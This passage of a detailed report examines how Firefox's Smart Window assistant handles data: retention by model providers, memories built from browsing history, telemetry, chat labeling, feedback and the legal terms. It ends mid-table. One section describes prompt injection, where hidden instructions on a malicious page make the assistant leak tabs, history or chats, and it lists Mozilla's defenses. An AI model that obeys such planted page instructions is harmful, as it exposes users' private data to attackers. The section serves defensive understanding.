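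Outsiders cannot confirm this, however, because Mozilla has not published the contracts. Mistral's standard retention terms vary even among its own features. Its OCR service, which reads text from scanned documents, has zero data retention by default, but two related features that use vision models do not. Google and Mistral might also allow different exceptions to zero data retention.

Taken literally, "No" is too strong. The models may run in different countries, and their hosts may be subject to different courts. This could matter to a French user choosing between Mistral and Gemini, even if neither provider keeps the prompt.

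If a user selects Mistral, other providers may also still receive part of the chat. In the January code, Mozilla used separate settings for the chat, for generating chat titles and for suggesting follow-up questions. If Firefox couldn't find settings for the user's preferred model, it used a default, which was Qwen for all of these features. Unless Mozilla added Mistral settings for each feature, part of the chat could go to the company running the default model. Mozilla may have changed this before adding Mistral to the menu.

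Firefox sends the earlier messages again with each follow-up, so if someone starts a chat with Gemini and continues it with Mistral, Mistral may also receive the messages written for Gemini. This matters little for storage if both providers really keep nothing, but it would matter if their terms differed.

### When a court orders a company to keep chats

A lawsuit against OpenAI shows why it matters whether a company deletes data after 30 days or never stores it. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers later argued that chats OpenAI was deleting might contain evidence, such as examples of people using ChatGPT to get around paywalls.

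On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. Under the order, it had to keep them, along with temporary chats. OpenAI told customers that the order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without a zero-retention agreement.

OpenAI explained that the order did not affect API requests sent under a zero-retention agreement, because it had not stored the prompts or answers. It also told customers that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, even though they store conversations.

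OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the order stayed in place for over four months. In October 2025, Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended the general duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September. OpenAI could return to its normal deletion schedule for most users, but it still had to keep the logs already saved under the order and preserve data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

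The order predates Smart Window, and it would not have applied to Mozilla's gpt-oss option merely because OpenAI made the model. A court can only order a company to preserve data that passes through systems it owns or controls, so whether an order applies depends more on who hosts the model than on who made it.

If Mistral received a similar order under its 30-day default, it would have up to a month of prompts to preserve, and new ones would accumulate for as long as the order lasted. With zero data retention, it should have no prompts to preserve when the order arrives. A court might still try to make a provider start recording data it does not normally store. Mozilla's contract could require Mistral to resist such an order or to notify Mozilla, but a contract cannot override a valid court order.

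## How Smart Window builds memories from browsing history

To create memories, Firefox sends browsing data to a server in the background, even when the user hasn't asked the assistant anything. The data can include pages the user visited in a classic window, with no assistant on screen.

The finished memories are short. Mozilla's examples include "Follows WNBA league standings" and "Plans trips to Austin". Firefox has to process far more data than this to produce them, so the privacy of memories depends on both what happens to that data and where Firefox stores them.

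### Which activity Firefox can learn from

Firefox can build memories from browsing history in classic and Smart Windows, from chats with the assistant, or both. In early 2026, Mozilla replaced Smart Window's original single switch for memories with separate settings for browsing and chats, so users can allow memories from their chats but not from their history. Firefox never uses activity from private windows.

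It is unclear whether these settings are on when someone starts using Smart Window. In its main support article, Mozilla writes that it creates memories "if you turn on learning from your activity", which sounds like an opt-in. In its article on memories, Mozilla writes that Firefox "may create initial memories" when someone uses Smart Window, and explains how to uncheck both settings. The two descriptions are compatible if Firefox asks about memories during setup. Users can check the settings to see whether they are on.

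In Mozilla's March 2026 code, Firefox could create memories only if the user had enabled Smart Window, accepted its terms and left the relevant source switched on, and only while a Smart Window was active. Closing Smart Window only paused the updates. When the user reopened it, Firefox could use whatever they had browsed in the meantime.

### The first run

The first time Firefox creates memories, it reviews up to 60 days of browsing data or 3,000 items, whichever limit it reaches first. In the March code, an item is a visit, so opening the same page ten times counts as ten items. For someone who makes 100 visits a day, the 3,000-item limit would cover the last 30 days. The first run doesn't wait for new activity, because Mozilla set its minimum number of new pages to zero.

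At that time, Firefox sent the server only a selection of data from the 3,000 visits. It first grouped the visits into sessions, which under the default settings in Mozilla's code could last up to two hours, with gaps of up to 15 minutes between visits. It then scored page titles and searches by importance and selected up to 100 titles and 10 groups of searches. For memories from chats, it used up to 50 of the user's messages. The limits in the support article therefore describe how much history Firefox reads on the computer, rather than the much smaller amount it sent.

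In the April version, the request for browsing memories contained only the titles, the searches and their scores. It did not include the text of the pages, which Firefox does send when the assistant needs it for a chat. A title such as "Book a knee surgery consultation" still reveals most of what the server would learn from the page.

By December, Mozilla had reorganized the process so that it merges page visits, searches and chat messages into one timeline and divides the timeline into sessions. This should help the model interpret activity in context, for example by linking a question about hotels to the travel pages the user was reading. It also gives the server a more connected record of what the user was doing.

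The newer design may also send more data. Firefox discards a session only if it clearly contains nothing useful, and a single search or meaningful page title is enough to keep it. If a session contains a substantial chat, Firefox also keeps the trivial browsing around it. The limit of 100 titles may no longer apply.

### When Firefox updates the memories

After the first run, Mozilla lists three situations in which Firefox may update the memories:

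- The user has visited at least 30 new pages since the last update.
- The user has made at least 10 visits within 60 days and their browsing has changed noticeably.
- The user has sent at least 10 new messages in Smart Window.

To detect a change in browsing, Mozilla's April code compared sessions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, and average surprisal, which measures how unexpected something is given what came before. Someone who usually reads football news and then spends an evening on mortgage websites would probably score high on both. Detecting such changes helps keep memories current, but it also makes an update more likely when something in the user's life has changed, such as their job or health.

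Mozilla has probably since dropped this trigger. The December code no longer has a separate component for detecting such changes, and the scheduler responds only to new pages and new messages.

Later runs also cover less history than the first one. In March, Firefox read up to 500 visits made since the previous run and selected up to 60 titles. Mozilla's *memory generation schedule updates*, a change for Firefox 149, set the minimum gap between runs to six hours for browsing and four hours for chats, so Firefox could create memories from browsing about four times a day at most.

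By December, a single schedule covered both sources. Firefox checks every two minutes whether there is enough new activity and whether the waiting period is over. It saves the time of the last run, so restarting the browser doesn't cause an extra one.

### From visited pages to a saved memory

In the April code, Firefox made up to three kinds of request to a language model:

1. It sent the titles and searches, or the chat messages, and asked for draft memories.
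2. It sent the drafts along with the user's existing memories and asked the model to remove duplicates.
3. It sent the remaining drafts and asked the model to filter out sensitive ones, such as those about medical or financial matters.

Firefox then saved the remaining memories on the user's computer. Each request included a Mozilla account token, as chat requests do.

The December code keeps the same basic order. The model drafts memories from each batch of sessions, then a single request removes sensitive memories and poor ones, such as those that are too generic or only briefly relevant.

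The table below continues the invented example of Claire, who asked about black sneakers while a clinic's website was open. It shows what might happen to some of her other browsing.

| Claire's activity | What Firefox sends | Draft memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several vegan recipes and the search "are Oreos vegan" | Page titles and the search | "Prefers vegan recipes and cuisine" | Saved on her computer |
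| A clinic's booking page | The title, unless a check on her computer blocks it | "Is considering knee surgery" | Removed as sensitive |
| One visit to a weather forecast | The title | "Checks the weather" | Removed as too generic |
| A page about diabetes in a private window | Nothing | None | Nothing to save |

The second row shows the main weakness of this order. The filter stops Firefox from saving a memory about knee surgery and adding it to later prompts, but by then the clinic's page title has already reached the server. Mozilla writes that it has filters "to help prevent memories on sensitive topics like health, finance, and legal". This promise covers only the memories Firefox saves, so Mozilla may still process information about those topics.

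The filter may also miss some sensitive memories, because the April version checked only the short summaries. "Cooks low-potassium meals" looks like a food preference, but people often follow this diet because of kidney disease. The model also had to give its reasoning for each draft, and Firefox kept this reasoning with the memory without filtering it. A harmless summary could therefore be stored with a sensitive explanation on the user's computer.

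The design is cautious in one respect. If Firefox could not read the model's response to the filtering request, it saved none of the drafts from that batch.

### What Firefox removes before sending

Firefox removes some information locally before it contacts the server. The March code for reading the history used a blocklist and a detector for sensitive personal information. Mozilla tests how Firefox handles a page title that contains a blocked word, and also tests a function that cleans up titles.

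The detector looks for government ID numbers, payment card and bank account details, email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses and street addresses. In April, it covered American and Canadian ID numbers. By December, Mozilla had added France's INSEE number and Britain's National Insurance and NHS numbers, which fits the French launch and the planned expansion to the United Kingdom.

These details mostly have recognizable formats. A payment card number is easy to detect without understanding the page it came from, but a page title such as "Living with type 2 diabetes" contains no identifying number. The blocklist could catch that title if it includes the word "diabetes", but no list of words will cover every way of describing an illness or a debt, so some raw history about health or money will probably reach the server.

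Mozilla could reduce this by filtering topics on the device. Firefox already uses small local models to separate chats from searches and to find memories related to a question. A similar model could remove many obviously medical or financial titles before Firefox sends the rest. It would make more mistakes than a large model and might not work on computers with little memory, but Mozilla could keep the later filter as well.

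### Whether a third-party model does the work

Mozilla writes in the Privacy Notice that it processes the data for memories "on a Mozilla server" by default, and mentions third-party language models only when describing the assistant's answers. Antipov (2026), in *Очистили историю в Firefox?* ("Cleared your history in Firefox?"), an article on a Russian security news site, summarized the process in the same way. A reader of either text could easily conclude that only Mozilla receives the browsing history.

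The code suggests otherwise, at least for early 2026. In a January comment, Mozilla said that memory creation used Smart Window's general AI settings and would probably get its own later. The default chat model at the time was Qwen, which Google very likely hosted. If memory creation used the same model, selected page titles and searches went through Mozilla to Google.

By March, Firefox had a separate connection for creating memories, which Mozilla could point to a different model. The connection still used a Mozilla account token and requested answers from a language model. These details fit either an outside provider reached through the Mozilla proxy or a model that Mozilla runs itself. An outside provider is more likely, because the proxy mainly forwards requests to other companies' models.

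If a third party creates the memories, the Privacy Notice leaves out an important recipient. The provider shouldn't receive the user's account or IP address, but it would receive selected parts of their browsing history that they never chose to include in a question. Users would depend on that provider's promise of zero data retention for their browsing history as well as their chats.

Mozilla could use the same model to create memories for all users, whichever one they pick from the menu for chats, so choosing Mistral doesn't necessarily mean that Mistral creates the memories.

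### What "not accessible to Mozilla" means

In its support article on memories, Mozilla says that Firefox stores memories on the device and that "the data is not accessible to Mozilla". The next sentence is "To generate memories, Mozilla servers briefly process this data". Taken literally, these statements conflict, because a server needs access to data to process it.

The two statements are consistent if "the data" in the first means the saved memories and "this data" in the second means the browsing history and chats used to create them, which is probably what Mozilla meant. On this reading, Mozilla can't open the list of memories on someone's computer, but its servers handle the original data while they produce the list.

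Another possibility is that no Mozilla employee can look at the data during processing. The article supports this reading less, since it then discusses storage and logs and doesn't mention staff access.

Even for the saved memories, "not accessible" is too broad, and "Mozilla doesn't keep a copy" would have been more accurate. The server produces the memories before sending them to the device. In the April code, Firefox also sent existing memories back to the server whenever it checked new drafts for duplicates, and it sends relevant ones with chat prompts.

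Mozilla writes that it does not store or log the data "beyond what is needed to complete the request". This allows temporary storage while the request is running, which is hard to avoid, but Mozilla states no time limit.

### The complaint about earlier history

In March 2026, OMG! Ubuntu tested Smart Window in a beta version of Firefox 149 and found memories based on searches and website visits from months earlier. The reviewer had expected Firefox to learn only from activity after they enabled the feature, and said it had not warned them it would use their older history. They called this the "creepiest aspect" of Smart Window.

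According to the reviewer, Mozilla said this was a mistake. It planned to improve the setup process so that Firefox would create memories only from activity after the user opted in.

The code from that month supports the main complaint. Firefox looked back 60 days on the first run and didn't need any new browsing before it started. The reviewer's claim that Firefox had handed over their search history "for the past year or so" is probably an exaggeration, given the 60-day limit. Smart Window was unfinished and not yet enabled by default in beta versions.

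Around this time, Mozilla introduced separate settings for browsing and chats. The March code also checked whether the user had accepted the Smart Window terms before it created memories. The equivalent January code had no such check, although Firefox may have checked elsewhere.

After these changes, Smart Window still used browsing history from before the user opted in. Mozilla's support article on memories for Firefox 150 still described a first run over up to 60 days of browsing, and Antipov reported the same limits in September. The November Privacy Notice covers "websites you have visited" and doesn't exclude those earlier visits. Mozilla therefore seems to have disclosed the practice without making the change it had promised the reviewer.

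If Firefox now clearly asks users during setup whether it may learn from their past browsing, that is still an improvement, because they can refuse. But users may be willing to let an assistant learn from their future browsing and not from the last two months, and Smart Window has no separate setting for the older history. To keep that history out, they can clear it before enabling Smart Window or turn off learning from browsing before the first run. They may have very little time to turn it off, because the first run can start soon after a Smart Window becomes active.

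### How memories expire

In the Privacy Notice, Mozilla promises that memories "automatically expire after a limited period" unless later activity shows they are still relevant. Mozilla doesn't say how long that period is. A memory about vegan food could last indefinitely if the user keeps looking up vegan recipes, while one about a trip to Austin should eventually disappear.

In the December code, Firefox runs this cleanup separately from the creation of new memories, so old memories can expire even when it creates no new ones. However, the same scheduler runs both tasks. If that scheduler stops when no Smart Window is active, old memories may remain on someone's computer for longer than expected after they stop using the feature. Deleting the memories before then would avoid this.

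### What the controls do

Users can view their memories in the settings and delete them one at a time or all at once. They can't ask the assistant to create a specific memory, and memories do not sync between devices.

The other controls are easy to misunderstand because creating a memory, storing it and using it in an answer are separate steps.

| What the user does | Effect on new memories | Effect on existing memories |
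|---|---|---|
| Deletes history or chats | Firefox can't use the deleted items in later runs | None |
| Turns off both learning settings | Firefox stops creating them | Firefox still uses them in answers |
| Turns off memories for one chat | Firefox may still create memories from that chat | Firefox doesn't use them in that chat |
| Deletes a memory | Firefox may infer it again from new activity | Firefox removes that memory |
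| Browses in a private window | Firefox doesn't use that activity | None |

The first row is probably the most surprising. People often clear their history because they don't want a record of what they looked at, but a memory can preserve the gist of it. Antipov's article focuses on this problem. It also explains that users can delete memories in the settings, so its subheading goes too far in calling them an "undeletable" imprint of the user's online life.

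Mozilla may be working on a solution. The December code records which pages and chats each session came from, identifying each page by a hash, a short code calculated from its address. When a user deletes the originals, an existing or future function could use these records to find the affected memories. In its support article, Mozilla still tells users that deleting history and chats leaves memories in place, so they should delete the memories too.

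Turning off learning has a similar limitation, because existing memories continue to influence answers until the user deletes them or they expire. In Mozilla's *The Memories toggle button is displayed as ON after we Disable both* (2026), a tester reported that the memories button in Smart Window still appeared to be on after they had disabled both learning settings. Mozilla closed the report without making a change. The button controls whether the assistant uses memories, so the display may be technically correct, but it could confuse someone who thinks they have just turned memories off.

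Turning learning back on may also bring in activity from when it was off. In the March code, each run collected history and messages since the last run, and there were no runs while learning was off. Unless another part of Firefox reset the starting point, the next run could include pages the user had tried to exclude. A private window is a safer way to exclude them.

The control for a single chat is even narrower. It stops the chat from using memories, but Mozilla states that Firefox may still create memories from the conversation. OMG! Ubuntu understood the control to prevent both. Someone who wants to ask about a divorce without creating a memory would need to turn off learning from chats, then delete the chat before turning learning back on.

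Deleting a memory should remove its text from the computer. The March code has one kind of deletion that hides a memory but keeps it in storage, and another that removes it permanently. In a comment, Mozilla tells its developers to use permanent deletion when users no longer want Firefox to store a memory. Permanent deletion doesn't block the subject, so if Claire deletes the memory about vegan food and then looks up more vegan recipes, Firefox may create it again.

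## What is still kept or passed to others

### Chats saved on the computer

Firefox saves chats in a database on the user's computer, and this is probably the most complete record of what the user has asked the assistant. Users can reopen the chats from the New Tab page or the application menu. Mozilla does not sync them between devices.

The database contains questions and answers, and in Mozilla's tests for it, a chat also has a title, dates and the addresses of related pages. Firefox treats the text of pages the assistant reads as a type of chat message, so it probably saves some of that text too.

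On a shared computer, anyone who can open the same Firefox profile (the folder with bookmarks, history and settings) may be able to read the chats. Mozilla compares this to browsing history, but a chat can reveal more. In the invented example, Claire's history would show that she visited a clinic's website, while a chat might show that she is worried about telling her employer. Firefox's code can also search old chats by keyword, which makes one about surgery easier to find. Separate password-protected accounts on the computer should keep others in the household from seeing either the history or the chats.

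Mozilla's main support article doesn't mention a temporary chat mode, and a Smart Window can't also be a private window. Someone who wants no saved copy therefore has to delete the chat afterwards.

Chats probably stay on the computer until the user deletes them. Mozilla has announced an expiry period for memories but not for chats. Its code includes a function that shrinks the database when it grows too large, but the developers disabled the function's test because the function needed more work.

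Newer features may save more data. By December 2026, Mozilla had written code for a second local database, which stores what it calls Smart Pages. Firefox generates these pages from a conversation and saves each version with the inputs it used. Mozilla's November code also saved preview images for history results to disk and reused them across conversations. It isn't clear whether deleting a chat removes the Smart Pages or the preview images.

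### Whether clearing the history deletes chats

Clearing browsing data in Firefox also deletes chats, with some gaps. In *Add chats cleaner/sanitizer*, a January 2026 Mozilla request, the developer Gijs proposed that when users delete history from a certain period, Firefox should also delete chat messages from that period. Mozilla made a similar change in March, in *Update Clear browsing data and cookies to clear Chat Conversations*. It briefly reversed the change because of test failures, then restored it after finding that the failures had another cause.

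Since Firefox 150, when Smart Window's gradual release began, clearing browsing history for a time range also deletes chats from that range. Mozilla planned to mention chats in the checkbox label so that users wouldn't delete them unknowingly.

Deleting a single page from the history has a much smaller effect. Mozilla's tests check that Firefox removes the page's address from any chats that contain it but leaves the messages in place. If the assistant summarized an article about diabetes, the summary would remain after the user deleted the article from their history.

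Clearing recent history could also leave recent messages in older chats. In a separate January request, Mozilla's *Add "chats" to language for history deletion in clear recent history UI*, Gijs described the plan as deleting chats "created in that timeframe". If Firefox works this way, clearing the last hour would not delete a chat started yesterday, even if the user asked a sensitive question in it ten minutes ago.

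Under the March change, Firefox deletes chats only if Smart Window is enabled. Someone who blocks Smart Window before clearing their history might therefore leave old chats on the computer, unless blocking the feature removes them. Deleting the chats first avoids this risk.

### Usage data

Firefox sends Mozilla data, called telemetry, about how people use Smart Window. Mozilla lists the telemetry events and their fields in a public metrics file. The table shows some of the events in the April 2026 version.

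| Event | When Firefox records it | Some of the fields |
|---|---|---|
| `chat_submit` | The user sends a message | Chat identifier, message number, model, length in tokens, number of memories and tabs |
| `search_submit` | The user runs a search | Search provider, number of characters |
| `get_page_content` | Firefox reads a page for the assistant | Number of characters, time taken |
| `model_response` | An answer arrives | Request identifier, delay, error code |
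| `chat_retrieved` | The user reopens an old chat | Number of messages, minutes since the chat ended |
| `memories_nuke` | The user deletes all memories | None |

The April file has no field for the text of a question, an answer or a web page. For searches, Firefox reports the length of the search terms but not the words. Similarly, when a user clicks a history result, Mozilla's code reports the result's position in the list but not its title or address.

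Each conversation has a unique identifier, `chat_id`, and a message number, `message_seq`, that shows how far it has progressed. Mozilla can use them to put a chat's events in order. For Claire's sneaker question, Mozilla could learn that someone used the sidebar, that the message included two memories, and that Firefox then read five pages of about 10,000 characters each. It would not learn from these events that the pages were about sneakers.

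Every event in the file has the setting "expires: never", which means that Mozilla has set no date to stop collecting that type of event. The setting doesn't determine how long Mozilla keeps each record, and the Smart Window Privacy Notice doesn't specify a retention period either.

The flow ID sent with chat requests could connect these events to Mozilla's server logs. In Mozilla's *[meta] Smart Window E2E Telemetry Flow*, thasan planned dashboards that would let staff follow a request from the user's click to the server. Since the Mozilla proxy also receives the user's account ID, Mozilla could in principle link usage data to an account. There is no evidence that it does this, and tracing faults is a good reason to connect usage data with server logs.

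Firefox has a general privacy setting that controls whether it sends technical and interaction data. Turning it off should stop the events in the table. It probably won't affect the server logs, because Mozilla can create those from the chat requests.

### Labels that a model gives to chats

Usage data also includes some information about what people discuss. In its June 2026 code, Mozilla had a language model read a sample of conversations and label them. The process works like this:

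1. After an answer, Firefox checks whether the chat meets a condition, such as reaching a certain number of turns. It then decides at random whether to include the chat in the sample.
2. If so, Firefox sends the conversation to a language model with instructions for labeling it.
3. Firefox accepts only labels from a fixed list and replaces anything else with "unknown".
4. Firefox sends Mozilla the label along with the chat identifier, the turn number and the model that the user was chatting with.

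The June code supported labels for a conversation's category and for whether it was successful. Firefox downloads the detailed instructions, the list of permitted labels and the sampling rates from Mozilla, so Mozilla can change them without releasing a new version of the browser. The source code alone doesn't show what share of chats Mozilla samples.

Firefox may also send a chat for labeling after the user has finished with it. Mozilla scheduled a second round of labeling about once a day for chats stored on the computer, apparently those Firefox had already sampled. Firefox skips any chat the user has deleted by then.

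Mozilla calls this system LLMaaJ, for "LLM as a judge". In Mozilla's *[Monitor Agent][Models] LLMaaJ telemetry around monitor categorization*, a developer said that it "does not retain any prompt data" and keeps only the model's label. As described, the system is consistent with the promise not to save conversations. It also fits the promise that staff won't review chats without consent, because a model reads them instead.

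The labeling might still surprise users. In the Privacy Notice, Mozilla mentions processing data to improve features but does not describe the labeling. Mozilla also chooses the model for this task, so a chat with Mistral could go to another company for labeling. A category can itself be sensitive if the list includes topics such as health or debt.

The two June files don't check whether the user has turned off usage data or is using a custom endpoint. Firefox may check elsewhere. If it doesn't, turning off usage data would keep the label from reaching Mozilla but wouldn't stop Firefox from sending the conversation to the model. The same could happen to someone who runs a model on their own computer to keep chats private. The labeling code was still in Firefox in November.

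### Feedback and shared chats

Each answer has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Clicking one opens a pop-up where the user can write a comment and, for negative feedback, select reasons such as a wrong or overly personal answer. The feedback goes to Mozilla when the user submits it.

In June 2026, Mozilla's *Send feedback about Smart Window* listed the data included in feedback: the thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, any comments, the browser's language, the model, the length of the conversation, and the Firefox and Smart Window versions. Mozilla promised to delete feedback after one year. Only an approved group of Firefox team members can read it, to improve the product and conduct safety reviews.

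The list did not include the chat itself, but Mozilla was adding it at about that time. With the change in Mozilla's *Send user feedback payload via Glean*, submitting feedback also sends the conversation history. Testers confirmed that this worked in Firefox 152.0.4, the public release. Mozilla wanted the history because staff had trouble understanding and reproducing reported problems without it.

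The pop-up shows a preview of the chat and has a checkbox called "Include page content". If it is checked, the report includes the text the assistant read from web pages. The test instructions include unchecking it for the second test, which suggests it is checked by default. Unchecking it removes the page text but not the assistant's answers, so a summary of a medical article would still reach Mozilla.

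Mozilla classified the chat log as "highly sensitive", its label for data that needs a stricter internal review, and separated it from the technical details. This sensible precaution also makes the June article's description of feedback as "anonymous" harder to defend. Even if Mozilla attaches no browser ID or IP address, a shared chat could contain a greeting from a shop's website, such as "Hi Claire, deliver to Guelph?" The article warns users not to put personal information in their comments, but that doesn't help if the information is already in the chat.

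The one-year limit probably applies to chat logs too, since Mozilla applied it to all feedback submissions. But Mozilla wrote the article for a version of the form that didn't send chat logs. Withdrawing a report could also be difficult, because Mozilla may be unable to find it without an identifier.

The feedback pop-up told users that Firefox would share feedback data when they submitted the report, but Firefox also attached some of that data to other actions in the pop-up. Mozilla corrected this in *Gate smart_window_user_feedback_data to primary button submit event only*, which limited the data to the submit button. Firefox may still record an ordinary usage event when someone clicks a thumb, but it should not share the chat unless they press submit.

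### Experiments

In the Privacy Notice, Mozilla reserves the right to offer experimental features temporarily and to process more data for them, which may include browsing data, location, settings, and technical and interaction data. The list omits "content", a separate category in the notice that probably covers chat text, so it does not seem to allow Mozilla to collect conversations through experiments.

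"Browsing data" is still a broad term that could mean a count of pages or a list of their addresses. Mozilla promises to announce substantive changes more prominently, for example through a notification in Firefox. It doesn't describe a separate way to refuse the experiments, though blocking Smart Window should prevent them. It also doesn't say how long it keeps data from the experiments.

### Web searches through Exa

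The assistant's web searches through Exa happen automatically, and Mozilla's support article mentions no setting to turn them off.

Mozilla sends each query to Exa on the user's behalf, without personal identifiers that link it to them, so Exa should not receive the user's account or IP address. As with model providers, the text of the query may still contain identifying details. If a user asks which clinics near them offer knee surgery, the query might include their town and the operation.

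Mozilla does not specify how long Exa keeps queries. Its support article sends readers to Exa's website for more information, and its statement that chat data is not stored covers only Mozilla and the "AI model providers". Exa's own terms may apply, or Mozilla may have negotiated stricter ones. Until Mozilla publishes the arrangement, it would be unwise to assume that Exa has agreed to zero data retention.

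Firefox then reads some of the pages Exa finds. Those websites receive a visit as well, even though the user never clicked on them.

### The user's own search engine

Firefox sends text it classifies as a search to the user's default search engine, such as Google or DuckDuckGo. Unlike Exa, the search engine deals with the user directly, so it can see their IP address and may recognize them from cookies or a login.

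Mozilla explained on its community forum that users can override Firefox's decision with a Smart Bar menu for choosing between chat and search. Choosing chat keeps the text away from the search engine but sends it to Mozilla and a model provider, and the assistant may still search the web through Exa. Someone who would rather send a sensitive question to a search engine they trust can choose search, or use a classic window, which doesn't involve the assistant.

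### Custom endpoints

Because a custom endpoint bypasses the Mozilla proxy, its effect on privacy depends almost entirely on where the model runs.

Mozilla's *Custom Models in Smart Window* uses OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, as its example of a remote endpoint. The user creates an account there, copies a secret key into Firefox and chooses a model. Mozilla no longer receives the chat request, but OpenRouter receives the user's IP address and a key that identifies their account. It may pass the prompt to the company that runs the model, so the user has to check both companies' terms. Mozilla also points users to free models on OpenRouter, but free access can come with weaker privacy terms, as it does with some of Mistral's plans.

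A remote endpoint can be worse for privacy than a model from Mozilla's menu, because the user gives up both the proxy and the retention terms Mozilla has negotiated. It makes more sense for someone who already has a good agreement with a provider, such as a company with its own zero-retention contract.

With a local endpoint, the model can answer a question without Mozilla or a model provider receiving it, because programs such as Ollama and Lemonade Server run the model on the user's computer. The address begins with "localhost", which means the same machine, and no key is needed.

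The answers will usually be worse. Mozilla's example models have about 3 or 4 billion parameters, compared with 119 billion for Mistral Small 4. Mozilla's Lemonade instructions also set the context size, the amount of text the model can handle at once, to 8,192 tokens. The five sneaker pages could total roughly 12,000 tokens, so Claire's comparison would not fit without a larger setting or shorter extracts.

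"Local" applies only to the model that answers the chat. Firefox still has usage events for people with custom models, which record the model as "custom" instead of by name. Web searches and background page visits need the internet whichever model the user chooses. Mozilla doesn't make clear whether connecting a local model also changes where Firefox creates memories. Someone who wants as little data as possible to leave the computer can also turn off memory creation and usage data.

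### Malicious web pages

A malicious page may use prompt injection (hidden instructions) to make the assistant reveal information from the user's other tabs, history or chat. Limits on retention don't prevent this, because the attacker receives the data while the assistant is working and can keep it indefinitely. CyberInsider's *Firefox AI chatbot feature exposed users to email theft risk* described an attack of this type on Firefox's separate chatbot sidebar, which the security company ERNW had reported to Mozilla. For Smart Window, Mozilla lists several defenses, and its code gives more detail:

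- Besides shortening page titles, Firefox labels them as untrusted web data.
- Firefox marks conversations that contain private data or untrusted content, then restricts what the assistant can do. In Mozilla's code, nothing can remove a mark once Firefox has set it, and Firefox saves the marks with the chat.
- Mozilla's instructions to the model explain how to treat untrusted data.
- Mozilla develops new protections as it learns about new risks.

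Mozilla's developers wrote in a code comment that shortened titles "limit (but do not remove)" the danger. They also chose not to mark a conversation as untrusted just because it contains a shortened title, since titles appear in so many chats. This choice keeps the assistant useful but leaves attackers a small opening.

### Where each type of data ends up

In the table below, "not stated" means that Mozilla gives no period in its Smart Window notice or support articles.

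| Data | Who holds it | How long | How to stop or limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | The user's computer | Probably until the user deletes them | Delete the chats, or clear the history for that period |
| Smart Pages and preview images | The user's computer | Not stated | Not stated |
| Memories | The user's computer | A limited period, length not stated | Delete them and turn off learning |
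| Usage data | Mozilla | Not stated | Turn off technical and interaction data |
| Server logs of chat requests | Mozilla | Not stated | Use a custom endpoint |
| Labels for sampled chats | Mozilla, after a model reads the chat | Not stated | Turn off usage data and delete chats promptly |
| Feedback comments and technical details | Mozilla | One year | Don't press submit |
| Chat logs sent with feedback | Mozilla | Probably one year | Don't press submit, or uncheck page content to send less |
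| Extra data from experiments | Mozilla | Not stated | Block Smart Window |
| The assistant's web searches | Exa | Not stated | No setting described |
| Ordinary searches | The user's search engine | Depends on its policy | Change the search engine, or choose chat |
| Chats with a remote custom endpoint | The endpoint's operator, and possibly the company running the model | Depends on their terms | Use a local model |
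| Chats with a local custom endpoint | The user's computer | Probably until the user deletes them | Delete the chats and any logs the local program keeps |
| Data stolen through a malicious page | The attacker | Indefinitely | Avoid using the assistant on untrusted pages |

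## What the terms legally bind Mozilla to

Mozilla applies the Smart Window Terms of Use and Privacy Notice together with four older documents for Firefox and Mozilla accounts. If they conflict, the two Smart Window documents take precedence. The support articles, the product page and the September announcement rank below all six because users don't have to accept them. They mainly help explain what the binding documents mean.

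### Why the older documents still matter

The Smart Window Terms are short and leave many matters to Mozilla's older terms. For example, they don't limit Mozilla's liability, but the *Firefox Terms of Use* limit it to $500 and specify California law. Mozilla (2025) set the same limit in its terms for accounts. If a fault in the Mozilla proxy exposed someone's chats, Mozilla would probably rely on that limit.

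A French user could probably overcome it. EU rules let consumers keep the mandatory protections of their home country when a business directs its services there, and Mozilla launched Smart Window in France with official support for French. French law treats a term as unfair if it reduces a consumer's compensation for a company's breach. Mozilla also states in the Firefox terms that it does not intend to affect users' rights under their national law.

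The Smart Window notice gives no retention period for usage data, but in the older *Firefox Privacy Notice* Mozilla promises not to keep personal data for more than 25 months "in general". The standard period for interaction data, such as clicks, is 90 days. Both limits presumably apply to Smart Window too, though Mozilla allows itself exceptions.

### Where each promise appears

| Promise | Smart Window Privacy Notice | Support articles or product page | September announcement |
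|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla keeps no chats without permission | Yes | Yes | Yes, "by default" |
| Mozilla does not train models on chats | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model providers keep no chats | No | Yes | Yes, for "partners like Mistral" |
| All models follow the same data standards | No | Yes | No |
| Mozilla does not sell users' data | No | Yes | No |

The third row matters most for the Mistral partnership. In the Smart Window notice, Mozilla sets no limit on how long the model provider may keep a prompt. The documents that users accept when they turn on Smart Window therefore include no commitment to zero data retention.

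The closest substitute is a statement in the Firefox Privacy Notice that Mozilla's contracts require partners to handle personal data according to Mozilla's instructions. If Mozilla instructs Mistral to delete prompts immediately, Mistral has to do so. But Mozilla could later let Mistral store them for 30 days without contradicting that statement.

### When a public statement goes further than the notice

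Mozilla can be liable for a promise it makes only in an advertisement or on a help page. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company if its statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions, and accurate small print is not always a defense.

The riskiest statement in this respect is probably on Mozilla's product page, *Built for getting stuff done*, which says chat content is "only shared when you choose". Mozilla could argue that users choose to share a question with the model provider by sending it, but someone comparing browsers might reasonably read the statement differently.

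Individual Americans can't sue under the FTC's rules. California's unfair competition law allows private lawsuits, but the person suing must have lost money or property, which is hard to show with a free feature. Enforcement would therefore depend largely on regulators.

French consumers have more options. France bans misleading commercial practices, and its consumer protection authority, the DGCCRF, can investigate them. Separate rules also require digital services to match what consumers can reasonably expect from the company's public statements. These rules can apply when people provide personal data instead of paying, unless the company uses the data only to deliver the service or comply with the law. Mozilla also uses some data to improve its features, so the rules probably cover Smart Window. If so, a French user might be able to rely on the zero-retention promise even though it isn't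 in the notice.

Mistral published that promise on its website, so it could face a complaint about a misleading statement even if it has no contract with Smart Window users.

### What a French user can refuse

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal reason, called a lawful basis, for each use of personal data. Mozilla relies on three lawful bases in the Smart Window notice.

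| Lawful basis | Meaning | Mozilla's main uses | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
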